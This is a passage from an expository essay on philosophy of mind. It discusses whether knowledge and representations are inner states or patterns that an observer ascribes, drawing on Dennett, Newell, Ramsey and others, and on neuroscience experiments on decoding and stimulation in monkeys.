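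Empiricists can therefore say that perception, one's own or other people's, supplies the evidence in all these cases. But the inferences also rely on concepts such as cause, purpose and kind, and hearing about colours does not explain where those concepts come from. That part of the dispute depends more on evidence from newborns and chicks, which cannot learn through language what others have perceived.

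## Knowledge as something ascribed by an observer

In 1977 Dennett repeated a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing inside the program seems to match it. By contrast, people who argue over whether concepts are innate or come from perception mostly assume that what a thinker knows is inside her.

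*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) examines how a program could come to behave like this. One uninteresting possibility is that the code contains a general rule for bringing out the highest-rated piece, and the running program regularly applies it and stores the goal "move the queen". The running program would then contain an item with the right content, even though the code would not. Cummins assumed that the program never stores such a goal, and described other ways the habit could arise.

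| How the program works | Why the queen comes out | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| It considers weaker pieces first and moves on if no move is aggressive enough | Few early moves are aggressive, so it soon reaches the queen | A way of scoring moves that suits the opening |
| It uses poor tactics for controlling the centre | Strong opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights | Weaker opponents |
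| It carries out an instruction to move the queen early | The instruction applies | Deleting the instruction |

The last case differs slightly from Dennett's story, since the code does contain the rule. But Cummins denies that even this program believes it should move its queen early. It carries out the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. For Cummins, a belief is a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence. The program may have beliefs in this sense about where the pieces stand, but not about when to move the queen. He accepts that information about the queen is in the system in some looser sense, and that it helps to explain the play.

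### Ryle on dispositions

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have had less trouble with the programmer's remark. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he argued that to say what someone knows or believes is to describe her dispositions, meaning what she does or would do in various circumstances. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, and its brittleness is not a separate part of it. Someone who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, warns others and imagines accidents. According to Ryle, the belief is this readiness to act, speak and think in certain ways, not a hidden item that causes it.

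Ryle supported this with a regress argument. Suppose that playing chess intelligently required a player to consult a rule before each move. She could consult rules well or badly, since she might pick one that doesn't suit the position. She would then need another rule for choosing the first one, and so on without end. So at some point she must know how to do something without consulting a rule. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about how to do it.

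Ryle also imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. He called this a category mistake, because the university is the way the things the visitor has seen are organised. On Ryle's view, someone who has read the whole chess program and still asks where its opinion about the queen is stored makes a similar mistake.

A familiar difficulty for Ryle is that what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. A skater who wants to fall through the ice will head for the thinnest part, so no list of actions follows from a belief alone. The philosopher Ned Block describes a related problem with defining intelligence as a disposition to give sensible answers, since "sensible" is already a mental notion. Even ordinary descriptions of behaviour have this problem, because the same movements could be a throw or, with a different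 mental cause, a dance to shake off ants.

### Computing behaviour from knowledge and goals

Newell avoided the skater problem by ascribing knowledge and goals together. His definition of knowledge relies on what he called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

Suppose a chess program can capture an undefended bishop with either its rook or its knight. Its king is also in danger, and either moving the king or capturing with the knight would protect it. An observer ascribes to the program the goals of winning material and protecting the king, and knowledge of which moves achieve them.

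- Capturing with the rook or capturing with the knight wins material.
- Moving the king or capturing with the knight protects the king.

Newell adds a rule that an agent prefers actions which serve both goals, so the observer predicts that the knight will take the bishop. She needs to know the rules of chess and the position, but nothing about the code. She can also predict the early queen moves if she adds that the program "knows" they help it to win. They don't help it to win, but Newell follows the practice in AI of using "knowledge" without requiring that what is known be true.

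Newell argued that knowledge could not be a finite structure in the program's memory. An observer can ask whether the queen can take a pawn now, whether it could after the bishop moves or if the rook were gone, and so on without limit. Any of these facts might affect what a good player does, and the observer cannot tell in advance which ones the program will work out. A list of everything the program knows about the position would therefore have no end, although the program is finite. The program has data structures and processes that derive facts from them when needed. He called this combination a representation, and summed up his view in the slogan that a representation is knowledge plus access to it.

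This definition attributes too much knowledge to agents. If they know whatever follows from what they know, then anyone who has learned the rules of chess knows whether White can always force a win, and nobody knows that. Newell replied that descriptions at the knowledge level are approximations. An observer can use them to predict that a woman will find her way to her own bedroom, but they are poor for predicting whether she will remember a telephone number she has just looked up. They also fail when goals conflict. Newell's example was a Frank Stockton story in which a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. An observer could know everything the princess knows and wants and still be unable to predict which door she will choose.

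### Can knowledge be stored?

In the 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying rules collected in interviews with experts. They often described this work as transferring knowledge from the expert's head to the machine. Clancey (1989), in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, argued that this description was mistaken, because knowledge is "not a substance that can be stored". On his account, a researcher who interviews a doctor builds a model, often for the first time, of how the doctor deals with patients and of the diseases themselves, rather than copying rules from the doctor's memory.

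Clancey compared knowledge to tennis elbow. A doctor cannot explain the condition by the player's body alone, or by the racket and court alone, because it results from a long history of interaction between them. He argued that a description of what someone knows is likewise an observer's description of the person together with her surroundings. Looking for that knowledge among the mechanisms inside her is a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

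The second of Cummins's chess programs fits this account well. Its queen comes out because opponents know how to exploit its tactics, so an engineer who studied the program by itself might never discover the habit. But the comparison with tennis elbow exposes a weakness in Clancey's argument. A doctor can examine the player's injured tendon away from the court, because a history of interaction can leave a lasting state in one of the things that interacted. Similarly, someone who learned the streets of Paris by walking them can still draw a map after moving to Rome. So we may need to know about a person's surroundings to say what she knows, even if a state inside her stores the results of what happened there.

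Clancey claimed support from Newell, who had written that knowledge can never be "actually in hand". However, Newell thought that the levels at which we describe computers are part of nature and do not exist only in the observer's mind. He argued that people can ignore the look of any object and attend only to its mass, but they cannot treat just any electrical circuit as one that performs logic, because only some circuits have the right organisation. Newell thought the same was true of the knowledge level, and he presented its existence as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong.

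The difference matters to an engineer checking the programmer's remark about the queen. According to Newell, when AI researchers say that a program knows something, they mean that some structure in it holds this knowledge and led to the action in the way the principle of rationality requires. An engineer who finds no such structure in the program therefore has a reason to reject the remark, even if it predicts the program's moves. According to Clancey, the engineer was wrong to expect such a structure.

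### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the state of the system's parts. From the design stance, she relies on what the system was built to do, so she can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what its gears are made of. From the intentional stance, she treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly. In a 1981 essay, he held that any system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

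Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but complained that Dennett made the levels depend on the observer. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave an account of what an observer gets right when she uses the intentional stance successfully. It begins with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, but sending the rule "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer.

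If some of the dots have the wrong colour, the sender can transmit the rule and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Listing nine exceptions takes about 90 bits, which is still a large saving. Ninety exceptions take about 900 bits, as many as the whole picture, and the sender still has to transmit the rule.

Anyone who looked at the picture with ninety wrong dots would still see the bars, however, and a better code can still exploit them. The sender first gives the number of exceptions, *k*, which takes 10 bits. She then numbers all the ways of choosing *k* dots out of 900 and sends the number of the right one:

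cost ≈ 10 + log₂ C(900, k)

where C(900, k) is the number of such choices. Bedau and Humphreys, who reprinted Dennett's essay, give the share of wrong dots in his six pictures as between 1% and 50%. The table shows what the exceptions would cost at those levels, without the rule.

| Wrong dots | Number | Cost at 10 bits each | Cost with the better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 80 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 428 |
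| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 735 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 828 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 905 |

With the better code, the bars still save space when a third of the dots are wrong, as long as the rule takes fewer than about 70 bits. When half are wrong, a dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, so the rule is useless.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. He argues that beliefs are real in this way. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. People have proved that a large enough pattern of cells can work as a computer, so it could play chess, though it would need around ten trillion cells. An observer could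 predict the pattern perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at every step. She could also work out the best chess move and translate it back into cells. The second method sometimes fails, but it replaces an immense calculation with one she can do in her head. If this chess player also had the queen habit, the programmer's remark would make her predictions better still.

A short description of behaviour is not always a reason to speak of beliefs. We could say that a thermostat switches on the heating because it wants warmth and thinks the room is cold. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a further condition, that no single simple mechanism explains exactly the same behaviour. The thermostat has such a mechanism, so ascribing beliefs and wants to it adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many different ways and in response to many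 different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food and thinks its behaviour will get it gives those cases a common explanation.

Bennett's condition implies, surprisingly, that the case for saying a chess program believes it should move its queen early is weakest when the program contains an explicit instruction to do so, because the instruction already explains everything that the remark about its "thinking" would explain. The remark would explain more if the program brought its queen out for many unrelated reasons in different games.

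### What "emergent" means here

In the passage about the queen, Dennett called such features of a program "emergent", in a sense he described as entirely innocent. He meant that the habit is a feature of how the whole process runs, and that no part of the process has the habit or contains a description of it. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense, because it can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

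"Emergent" sometimes means unpredictable, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a story in which scientists apply this idea to the behaviour of two connected computers. He doubts that it fits, since each step follows from a deterministic program. The queen habit is also fully predictable from the code and the opponent's moves. Anyone with enough patience could work through each game by hand and see the queen come out. They might not notice that this was a habit, but their calculation would still be complete.

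A pattern can be emergent and still have effects. Dennett asks readers to imagine a restaurant in New York and another in Tokyo, each with a sign in English offering a free lunch. The sign would draw a larger crowd in New York, where more passers-by can read it and believe it. Changing the sign's meaning would affect the crowd more than changing its colour. We can therefore use facts about belief to predict what would happen if someone changed the sign, and on Dennett's view this is enough to call them causal.

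### Fodor's demand for inner causes

Jerry Fodor thought beliefs must be causes in a stricter sense. He argued that because talk of beliefs predicts behaviour so well, the brain must contain separate structures that correspond to the beliefs and produce the behaviour. On this view, the pattern that observers see is a noisy picture of an orderly process inside, like the bars in Dennett's first pictures, which came from a program that printed perfect bars and then spoiled some of the dots.

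Dennett replied by producing similar bars in another way. He scattered black dots at random so that they clustered around five positions along each row. He then repeatedly picked three dots, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. After many repetitions the clusters had fairly sharp edges, although no step specified a bar. In his view, evolution and learning can produce orderly behaviour in a similar way. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. The crispness of a belief may come partly from the words we use to report it, which are distinct units even when the states they describe are not.

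This reply shows that Fodor cannot infer the inner structure from the success of the predictions alone, but it does not show that he is wrong about that structure. Settling that question requires examining the system's internals, as researchers do for machines when they probe a chess network's activations. Some philosophers have argued from the design of neural networks that beliefs need not have separate inner counterparts.

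Cummins's account also leaves Fodor with a good point about reasoning. A person who thinks she should get her queen out early can draw conclusions from this, such as that she should not block the queen with a bishop. If a friend shows her ten games she lost by bringing the queen out early, she may change her mind. The chess program can do neither. A follower of Dennett may answer that drawing conclusions and changing one's mind are further patterns in behaviour, which the program lacks. He would then have to accept that the programmer's remark captures only a small part of what we normally mean by "thinks", which seems right. Without separate inner states, it is harder to explain how one belief can figure in so many inferences, though an observer can see that it does without having the explanation.

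### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 Block described a machine whose behaviour would satisfy any observer. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person about chess or anything else, but Block thought it obvious that it has no intelligence of its own. If he is right, good behaviour is not enough for knowledge, and how the system produces that behaviour also matters.

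A version of the machine could copy the chess program by storing every position with the move the original program would make there. It would bring its queen out early in exactly the same games, so the programmer's remark would predict its moves just as well.

One reply is that nobody could build the conversation machine. If a conversation offered ten sensible continuations at each of only a hundred points, the programmers would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that holds such conversations must therefore work out its answers from something much smaller. Newell similarly says that a table of everything an agent knows would have to be infinite, so the agent must generate what it needs. Good behaviour over a very wide range of cases is then strong evidence that a system does more than look things up.

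Block can accept this, because his claim is about what intelligence consists in, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. The counterexample seems to succeed against the view that the right kind of behaviour is knowledge. It is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of knowledge, except in narrow tasks where a table is small enough to build. Chess programs have long used stored books of opening moves, and there are complete tables of the best moves for positions with up to seven pieces. An observer who watched only those parts of a game might credit the program with a deep understanding of these positions when it was looking up stored moves. She could find out by examining the program, or by changing the rules slightly and seeing whether it could adapt.

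### Patterns and the observer's interests

If observers ascribe knowledge, what a system knows may seem to depend on who is watching and what they want. Dennett accepts part of this. Suppose one person bets on the chess program's moves by assuming it thinks it should get its queen out early, and is wrong in one game out of five. Another uses a more complicated account of how the program reacts when its knights are under pressure, and is wrong in one game out of twenty. Both could make money, because the first method is quicker and allows more bets, while the second loses a smaller share of them. Dennett thinks both people have found real patterns, and that which pattern to use depends on what each person needs.

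However, Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* that an observer does not decide whether a given rule shortens a description of the data, or by how much. Her interests matter when she has to choose between rules that do shorten it, since some lose more detail and others take more effort to use. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose believers also see patterns everywhere but have not got rich by betting on them.

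Dennett takes the idea further than many philosophers would like. He imagines two observers who describe a woman, Ella, in terms of different beliefs and desires. Their predictions usually agree and are about equally good overall, but one observer predicts that she will kill herself and the other does not. He argues that even her suicide need not settle which observer had described her real beliefs, because each makes some mistakes and treats them as noise. A close look at her brain in the last seconds would favour one prediction, but an observer who used it would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Someone who shares Newell's view of levels could reply that this is a good reason to look. If one description matches the structures and processes that led to her action and the other does not, the first has more in its favour than its record of predictions.

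Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion that would reduce the observer's freedom in a similar way, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as showing a particular pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program should be enough to translate its states into the pattern's terms. Such a program could translate a chess computer's memory into positions and moves, because the same code for a knight recurs throughout the game. Someone could also claim that the molecules in a brick wall are playing chess, by assigning a chess position to each of their successive arrangements. But the arrangements have no regular connection with the positions, so the program would have to list them one by one, which means that the chess would come from the program, now about as long as the game record itself, and not from the wall.

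## When an inner state counts as a representation

An engineer looking for a chess program's representation of the queen has to decide what would count as one. Many states inside the program vary with events on the board, just as many states in an animal's brain vary with what it sees. The philosopher William Ramsey grew suspicious of how readily people call such states representations when he was a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, where researchers were developing neural network models of the mind. When he asked how the units in these models functioned as representations, he often got a shrug and the question "what else could they be doing?"

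Inner states might simply be causes. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argued that anyone who calls a state a representation should explain what it does as a representation that it would not do as a mere cause. He called this the job description challenge. A theory of what the state is about does not meet the challenge, because it assumes that the state is about something. Showing that the state responds reliably to one kind of thing is not enough either. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) illustrates this with the immune system, which responds reliably to infections although nobody thinks its job is to represent them.

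Ramsey compares imaginary cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One has rods at its sides that turn the steering wheel away from a wall when the wall pushes them in. Another has a groove with the same shape as the bend. As this car drives, a rudder moves along the groove, and the front wheels turn to match the rudder's direction. Ramsey thinks the rods only pass on pushes, while the groove stands in for the bend, because any explanation of how the second car gets round has to mention that the two shapes match. He concludes that classical AI programs, which solve many problems by running a model of the situation, contain real representations. He thinks most of the supposed representations in neural networks and neuroscience are relays like the rods.

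Other philosophers dispute this conclusion for opposite reasons. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that some detectors share every feature of map-like states such as the groove, so the groove must also be a mere cause. For example, if a rod slides further in as the car gets closer to the wall, its positions match the car's distances from the wall, and the steering depends on this match. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, defends theories that base content on such causal links, and he counts detectors as representations when they belong to a cognitive system.

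### Information, usefulness, format and use

People may have several different things in mind when they call a state a representation. A group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, did not try to agree on one definition. They distinguished four things that may be true of an inner state:

- It carries information, which means that it varies with something in the world.
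- The information is useful for the system's goals.
- The information is in a usable format, so that later stages could read it out.
- The system actually uses the state, which has an effect on later processing or behaviour.

A rat's brain may carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls. That information doesn't help the rat find cheese along the corridors, but it does help if the rat wants to climb out. Some engineers call any internal encoding a representation, requiring only that it carry information. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited she is.

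All four conditions apply when a monkey recognises an object. The output of its retina carries information about which object is in view, since everything the visual system later works out about the picture comes from that output. The information is useful because a monkey needs to tell a banana from a snake. But its format is awkward. Two views of a banana may have as little in common on the retina as two pictures of a triangle at different angles, so a simple weighted sum of the retina's signals will not separate bananas from snakes.

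A weighted sum of neurons' activity identifies objects much better in the inferotemporal cortex, an area in the lower part of the temporal lobe near the end of the visual pathway, than in the retina. In 2005 Chou Hung and colleagues recorded from neurons in this area in monkeys. Using a linear classifier, they could read out an object's identity and category about 125 milliseconds after its picture appeared, even when the object's size or position changed. The stages between the retina and this area changed the format of the information about the picture, but they cannot have added any and probably lost some.

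Later experiments showed that monkeys use this area to recognise objects. In 2006 Arash Afraz and colleagues had monkeys judge whether noisy pictures showed a face. Applying a weak current to neurons that respond to faces made the monkeys more likely to report a face. In 2019 Rishi Rajalingham and James DiCarlo temporarily switched off small patches of the area. The monkeys became worse at telling certain objects apart, and which objects they confused depended on the patch.

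The state in the inferotemporal cortex meets all four conditions. The retina's output meets three of them, since a monkey whose optic nerves have been cut sees nothing. A system can evidently use information that is still in an awkward format if later stages convert it to a better one.

### The same information in two formats

Two units are enough to show how the format can change while the information stays the same. Suppose they respond to neighbouring patches of a picture, with 1 for light and 0 for dark. There is an edge between the patches if exactly one of them is light, a relation logicians call exclusive-or. A third unit comes on only when both of the others are on.

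| Left | Right | Is there an edge? | Third unit | Left + right − 2 × third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

The left and right units together show whether there is an edge, but neither does alone. A linear readout outputs "edge" if a weighted sum of the units is above a threshold. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, it is correct in the first three cases but wrongly outputs "edge" in the last.

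No other choice gets all four right. Call the weights *u* and *v* and the threshold *t*. To answer "no" when both units are off, the readout needs *t* ≥ 0. To answer "yes" when only one unit is on, it needs *u* > *t* and *v* > *t*. But then

u + v > 2t ≥ t

so it also answers "yes" when both are on. The best possible score is three out of four.

The third unit adds no information, because the other two determine its value. But a readout that also subtracts twice that value, as in the last column, gets every case right with the same threshold of 0.5. The stages between the retina and the inferotemporal cortex presumably do something similar on a much larger scale.

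Whether a format is usable depends on what reads it. A reader that can perform an extra non-linear step could use the first two units. Baker and colleagues point out that single neurons can do some non-linear processing, and that the rest of a person's visual system is an elaborate decoder of the retina's output. They compare that output to an encrypted file, which is usable only by someone with the key. So anyone who claims that a brain area holds something in a usable format should say which later stage could use it.

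### Why decoding is not enough

Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on brain activity and infer from its success that the activity represents whatever the classifier can read out. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this principle the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. Its defenders reason that a neuron, like a linear classifier, adds up weighted inputs, so it could read out whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier will use any difference between two sets of recordings, including differences that the brain ignores or that the measurement method introduces.

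One of their examples is the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Neurons there that respond to lines of the same orientation form columns about 2 millimetres apart in humans. A typical brain scanner measures activity in blocks wider than this, so each block should blur the columns together. Yet classifiers can identify from a scan which way the lines in a picture were tilted. They may be using small accidents in how the blocks cover the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the picture's outer edges. In the last case, the classifier would succeed without using the columns.

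Even a classifier's high accuracy is a poor guide to which brain area contributes more to processing a feature. Kiley Seymour and colleagues could decode the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT, an area that specialises in motion. Most neurons in MT respond to particular directions, compared with fewer than half in V1. V1 may still represent motion, since some of its neurons respond to it and send signals to MT. A failure to decode a feature doesn't show that an area lacks information about it, either. Julien Dubois and colleagues could not identify individual faces from scans of a region in monkeys where recordings from single neurons show a strong response to identity.

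Decoding is more informative if the result correlates with how well people perform. In 2007 Mark Williams and colleagues scanned people as they judged shapes, and could decode a shape's category from activity in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital complex, a later area. In the early areas, decoding worked about as well when people answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. In the lateral occipital complex, it worked only when they answered correctly, which suggests that their answers depended on this area. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but do not think it sufficient, because an area's activity can correlate with behaviour merely because it influences another area that holds the information in the form the brain uses.

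### What disturbing the brain adds

Experimenters can test more directly whether the brain uses neural activity by changing that activity. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) describes experiments that did this in monkeys trained to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When experimenters chemically inactivated area MT, the monkeys did much worse on this task but as well as before on other visual tasks. When they stimulated a cluster of MT neurons that respond most strongly to one direction, the monkeys tended to answer as if the dots were moving in that direction.

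The second result is stronger evidence than the first. Inactivating an area could harm performance by cutting a connection that other areas need, just as unplugging a television stops the picture without showing that the power cable represents it. That kind of explanation works less well for stimulation, which pushes the monkey's answers towards the particular direction that the neurons prefer.

Combining the same methods can also show that the brain relies on some activity less than decoding suggests. When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, activity in the lateral intraparietal area builds up as they decide, so an experimenter can predict their decision from it. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues inactivated this area and found no measurable effect on the monkeys' decisions, although inactivating MT severely impaired them. But in 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found that inactivation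 biased the decisions at first and that the monkeys then compensated. Finding no effect may therefore mean either that the brain does not use the activity or that it can quickly find a substitute.

### Whether experimenters observe representations

Thomson and Piccinini conclude that representations are as real as neurons, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. For a sensory signal to count as a representation, they require that it carry information about something outside the system, that similar signals correspond to similar states of the world, and that the system use the signals to guide behaviour. Recordings show that activity in MT meets the first two requirements, since neighbouring clusters of neurons respond most strongly to similar directions of motion. The inactivation and stimulation experiments show that it meets the third.

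Their best argument compares the discovery of representations to the discovery of neurons. In the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or belong to separate cells. Better stains and microscopes, which had proved reliable independently of that dispute, settled it. The reliability of electrodes and stimulation likewise doesn't depend on philosophical disputes about representation.

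Drayson, in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, rejects this conclusion. Thomson and Piccinini's full definition supports her, because it requires that the system have the function of producing the signal in order to guide behaviour, and an electrode records only voltages. Someone who shares Ramsey's doubts could accept every measurement from MT and still describe the area as only a relay. The experiments establish that the state exists, varies with motion and affects the animal's choices, but calling it a representation requires a further argument about what representations are.

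### Content as a gloss on a calculation

According to *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2018), opponents of realism regard representations as "at best helpful glosses and at worst misleading metaphors". In 2014 the philosopher Frances Egan defended the milder of these views. One of her examples is a theory of how people reach for things, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. Suppose a cup is 30 centimetres to the right of some fixed point and 20 ahead of it, and the hand is 10 to the right and 5 ahead:

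(30, 20) − (10, 5) = (20, 15)

The hand then has to move 20 centimetres to the right and 15 ahead.

For Egan, the theory proper describes a circuit that subtracts one list of numbers from another. When scientists add that the first list stands for the cup, they give what she calls an intentional gloss, which connects the calculation with the ability they wanted to explain. Her main argument is that the gloss can change while the theory stays the same. An identical circuit that received its numbers from another creature's ears would perform the same subtraction, and a scientist would recognise it as the same mechanism. Scientists also choose the gloss to suit their question. Someone who studies reaching may say that the numbers stand for the cup, while someone who studies the eye may say that they stand for a point on the retina.

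A realist can reply that the subtraction explains why the result is (20, 15) but not why the hand arrives at the cup, which happens because the first list corresponds to where the cup is. People who put on prism glasses that shift the scene to one side at first reach too far to that side, and explaining this error requires mentioning that the numbers no longer match the cup's position.

Egan can accept that this match is real and makes a difference. She only has to deny that it gives the numbers one correct content, since they match the positions of the cup, its near surface and the light coming from it. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether anything besides a scientist's interests could make one of these the correct content, which is the problem of how content is fixed.

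### The steam governor

Tim van Gelder suggested in 1995 that the mind might work without representations, as James Watt's steam governor does. The governor, from the late eighteenth century, keeps an engine running at a steady speed. Today, a program could do this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed and calculating how far to move the steam valve. The program would store a number that stands for the speed.

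Watt used a spindle turned by the engine, with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed ω, the angle θ between an arm and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (l × ω²)

where *l* is the length of the arm and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39 degrees at 48 turns a minute and about 57 degrees at 57 turns a minute.

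An observer could therefore read the speed off the angle when the speed is steady. But the governor needs to act only when the speed changes. The arms then lag behind, so their angle depends on their existing motion as well as on the speed. The angle also affects the speed through the valve. Van Gelder argued that the equations for this mutual influence explain everything the governor does, and that saying the angle represents the speed adds nothing.

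In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed. The valve cannot respond to speed directly, so Watt added the arms, whose angle varies with speed and can control the valve. On this view the lag only makes the representation less accurate. The four conditions that Baker and colleagues distinguish seem to favour Bechtel. The angle carries information about the speed, the information is useful for keeping the engine steady, the linkage can respond to it directly, and the linkage does respond to it. So anyone who denies that the governor contains a representation has to argue that a representation must do more than carry information that the system uses.

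### Content and absent things

In a 2013 book, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that a state has content only if it can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but this does not make them true, and Hutto and Myin think the same goes for any inner state that merely varies with its surroundings, however useful it is. They hold that content appears only with language and shared human practices, and that perception and action do not need it. Rupert summarises their complaint as being that no existing theory explains how such states contribute to behaviour *as* representations.

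Defenders of representation answer that animals can act on things that are no longer there. Thomson and Piccinini describe a task in which a monkey keeps its eyes on the middle of a screen while a light flashes briefly somewhere else. After a delay of up to 40 seconds, the monkey has to look at the place where the light was. During the delay, most of the neurons that experimenters recorded in the prefrontal cortex stayed active in a way that depended on this place. The screen no longer shows where the light was, so the brain must carry that information.

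Hutto and Myin can agree that the flash leaves a lasting trace and still deny that the trace has content, since a slow fuse also links an earlier event to a later one. But a fuse has one fixed effect, whereas the trace can serve opposite actions. In 1993 Shintaro Funahashi and colleagues trained monkeys to look towards the remembered place on some trials and away from it on others. Many of the neurons responded according to where the light had been, whichever way the monkey was about to look. This makes the trace much more like a note of where the light was than like a fuse. Hutto and Myin could still ask what would make the note false, and answering them requires an account of how a state can be in error.

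Ward uses a similar idea for states that direct action, such as intentions. She counts such a state as a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to open a door, for example, may turn the handle with her hand, or use her elbow if she is carrying a box. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, the muscle it connects to is more likely to contract, but Ward sees no reason to describe this as a command to contract, because the cell just sets off one particular event. Thomson and Piccinini's definition of a motor representation is more lenient, requiring only that a representational system produce the signal in order to bring about some result. The nerve cell's firing might well qualify.

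### How researchers use the word

Neuroscientists sometimes define "representation" by how the brain uses it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) hold that a pattern of activity represents information about the world if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested whether researchers apply the word in roughly this way. They sent more than 14,000 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised the survey online. 736 people completed it, and the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

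The participants read about invented experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that its activity "represented" the faces, was "about" them, "identified" them, "carried information" about them, "processed" them or "responded" to them. Different participants read different versions of the first three experiments.

| Difference between the versions | Effect on whether scientists said "represents" |
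|---|---|
| The response came from one neuron or from a whole area | Little or none |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Clear for psychologists, not significant for neuroscientists |
| The area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces, or the text did not mention one | None found |

A large majority in all three fields said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists had to decide whether the word applied to a particular case, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle, so the average was not produced by two groups with opposite views. Both neuroscientists and psychologists were much more willing to say that the brain "responded" to faces or "processed" them.

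In a fourth experiment, a brain area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Philosophers of representation generally agree that a representation must be able to be wrong, as a map can be. Yet neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the area had misrepresented the house. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists should reform it or give it up.

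The cautious answers may also be explained by a strict concept of representation, since someone with such a concept should hesitate if all she knows is that an area responds to faces. The third experiment partly answers this objection, because participants who read about the larger network were no more willing to say "represents". But they read only that the area belonged to such a network. They saw no results from lesions or stimulation, the kind of evidence a strict user of the word would want.

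Richmond (2023), in a commentary, accepts that scientists are unsure which states to call representations but denies that this makes the concept useless. Engineers model traffic with the equations for fluids, and whether traffic is a fluid is beside the point. Similarly, calling brain activity a representation might bring in useful tools and questions even if nobody can say of every brain state whether it is a representation. Favela and Machery have since softened their view. According to The Transmitter (2025), a neuroscience news outlet, they now suggest that researchers may be able to use the word in slightly different ways without this being a problem, and that doing so may even help them communicate across disciplines.

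Richmond's comparison works best where the word "representation" only suggests a method. When researchers argue about whether activity in motor areas is part of the concept of kicking or a side effect of it, the answer depends on what they require of a representation. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) provides separate terms for separate findings. A response may be sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, or functional, meaning that the brain uses the response later. With these terms, a physiologist can report that the retina's output is sensitive to which object an animal is looking at but not invariant to where the object is, without first deciding whether to call that output a representation.

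## What makes a representation about one thing rather than another

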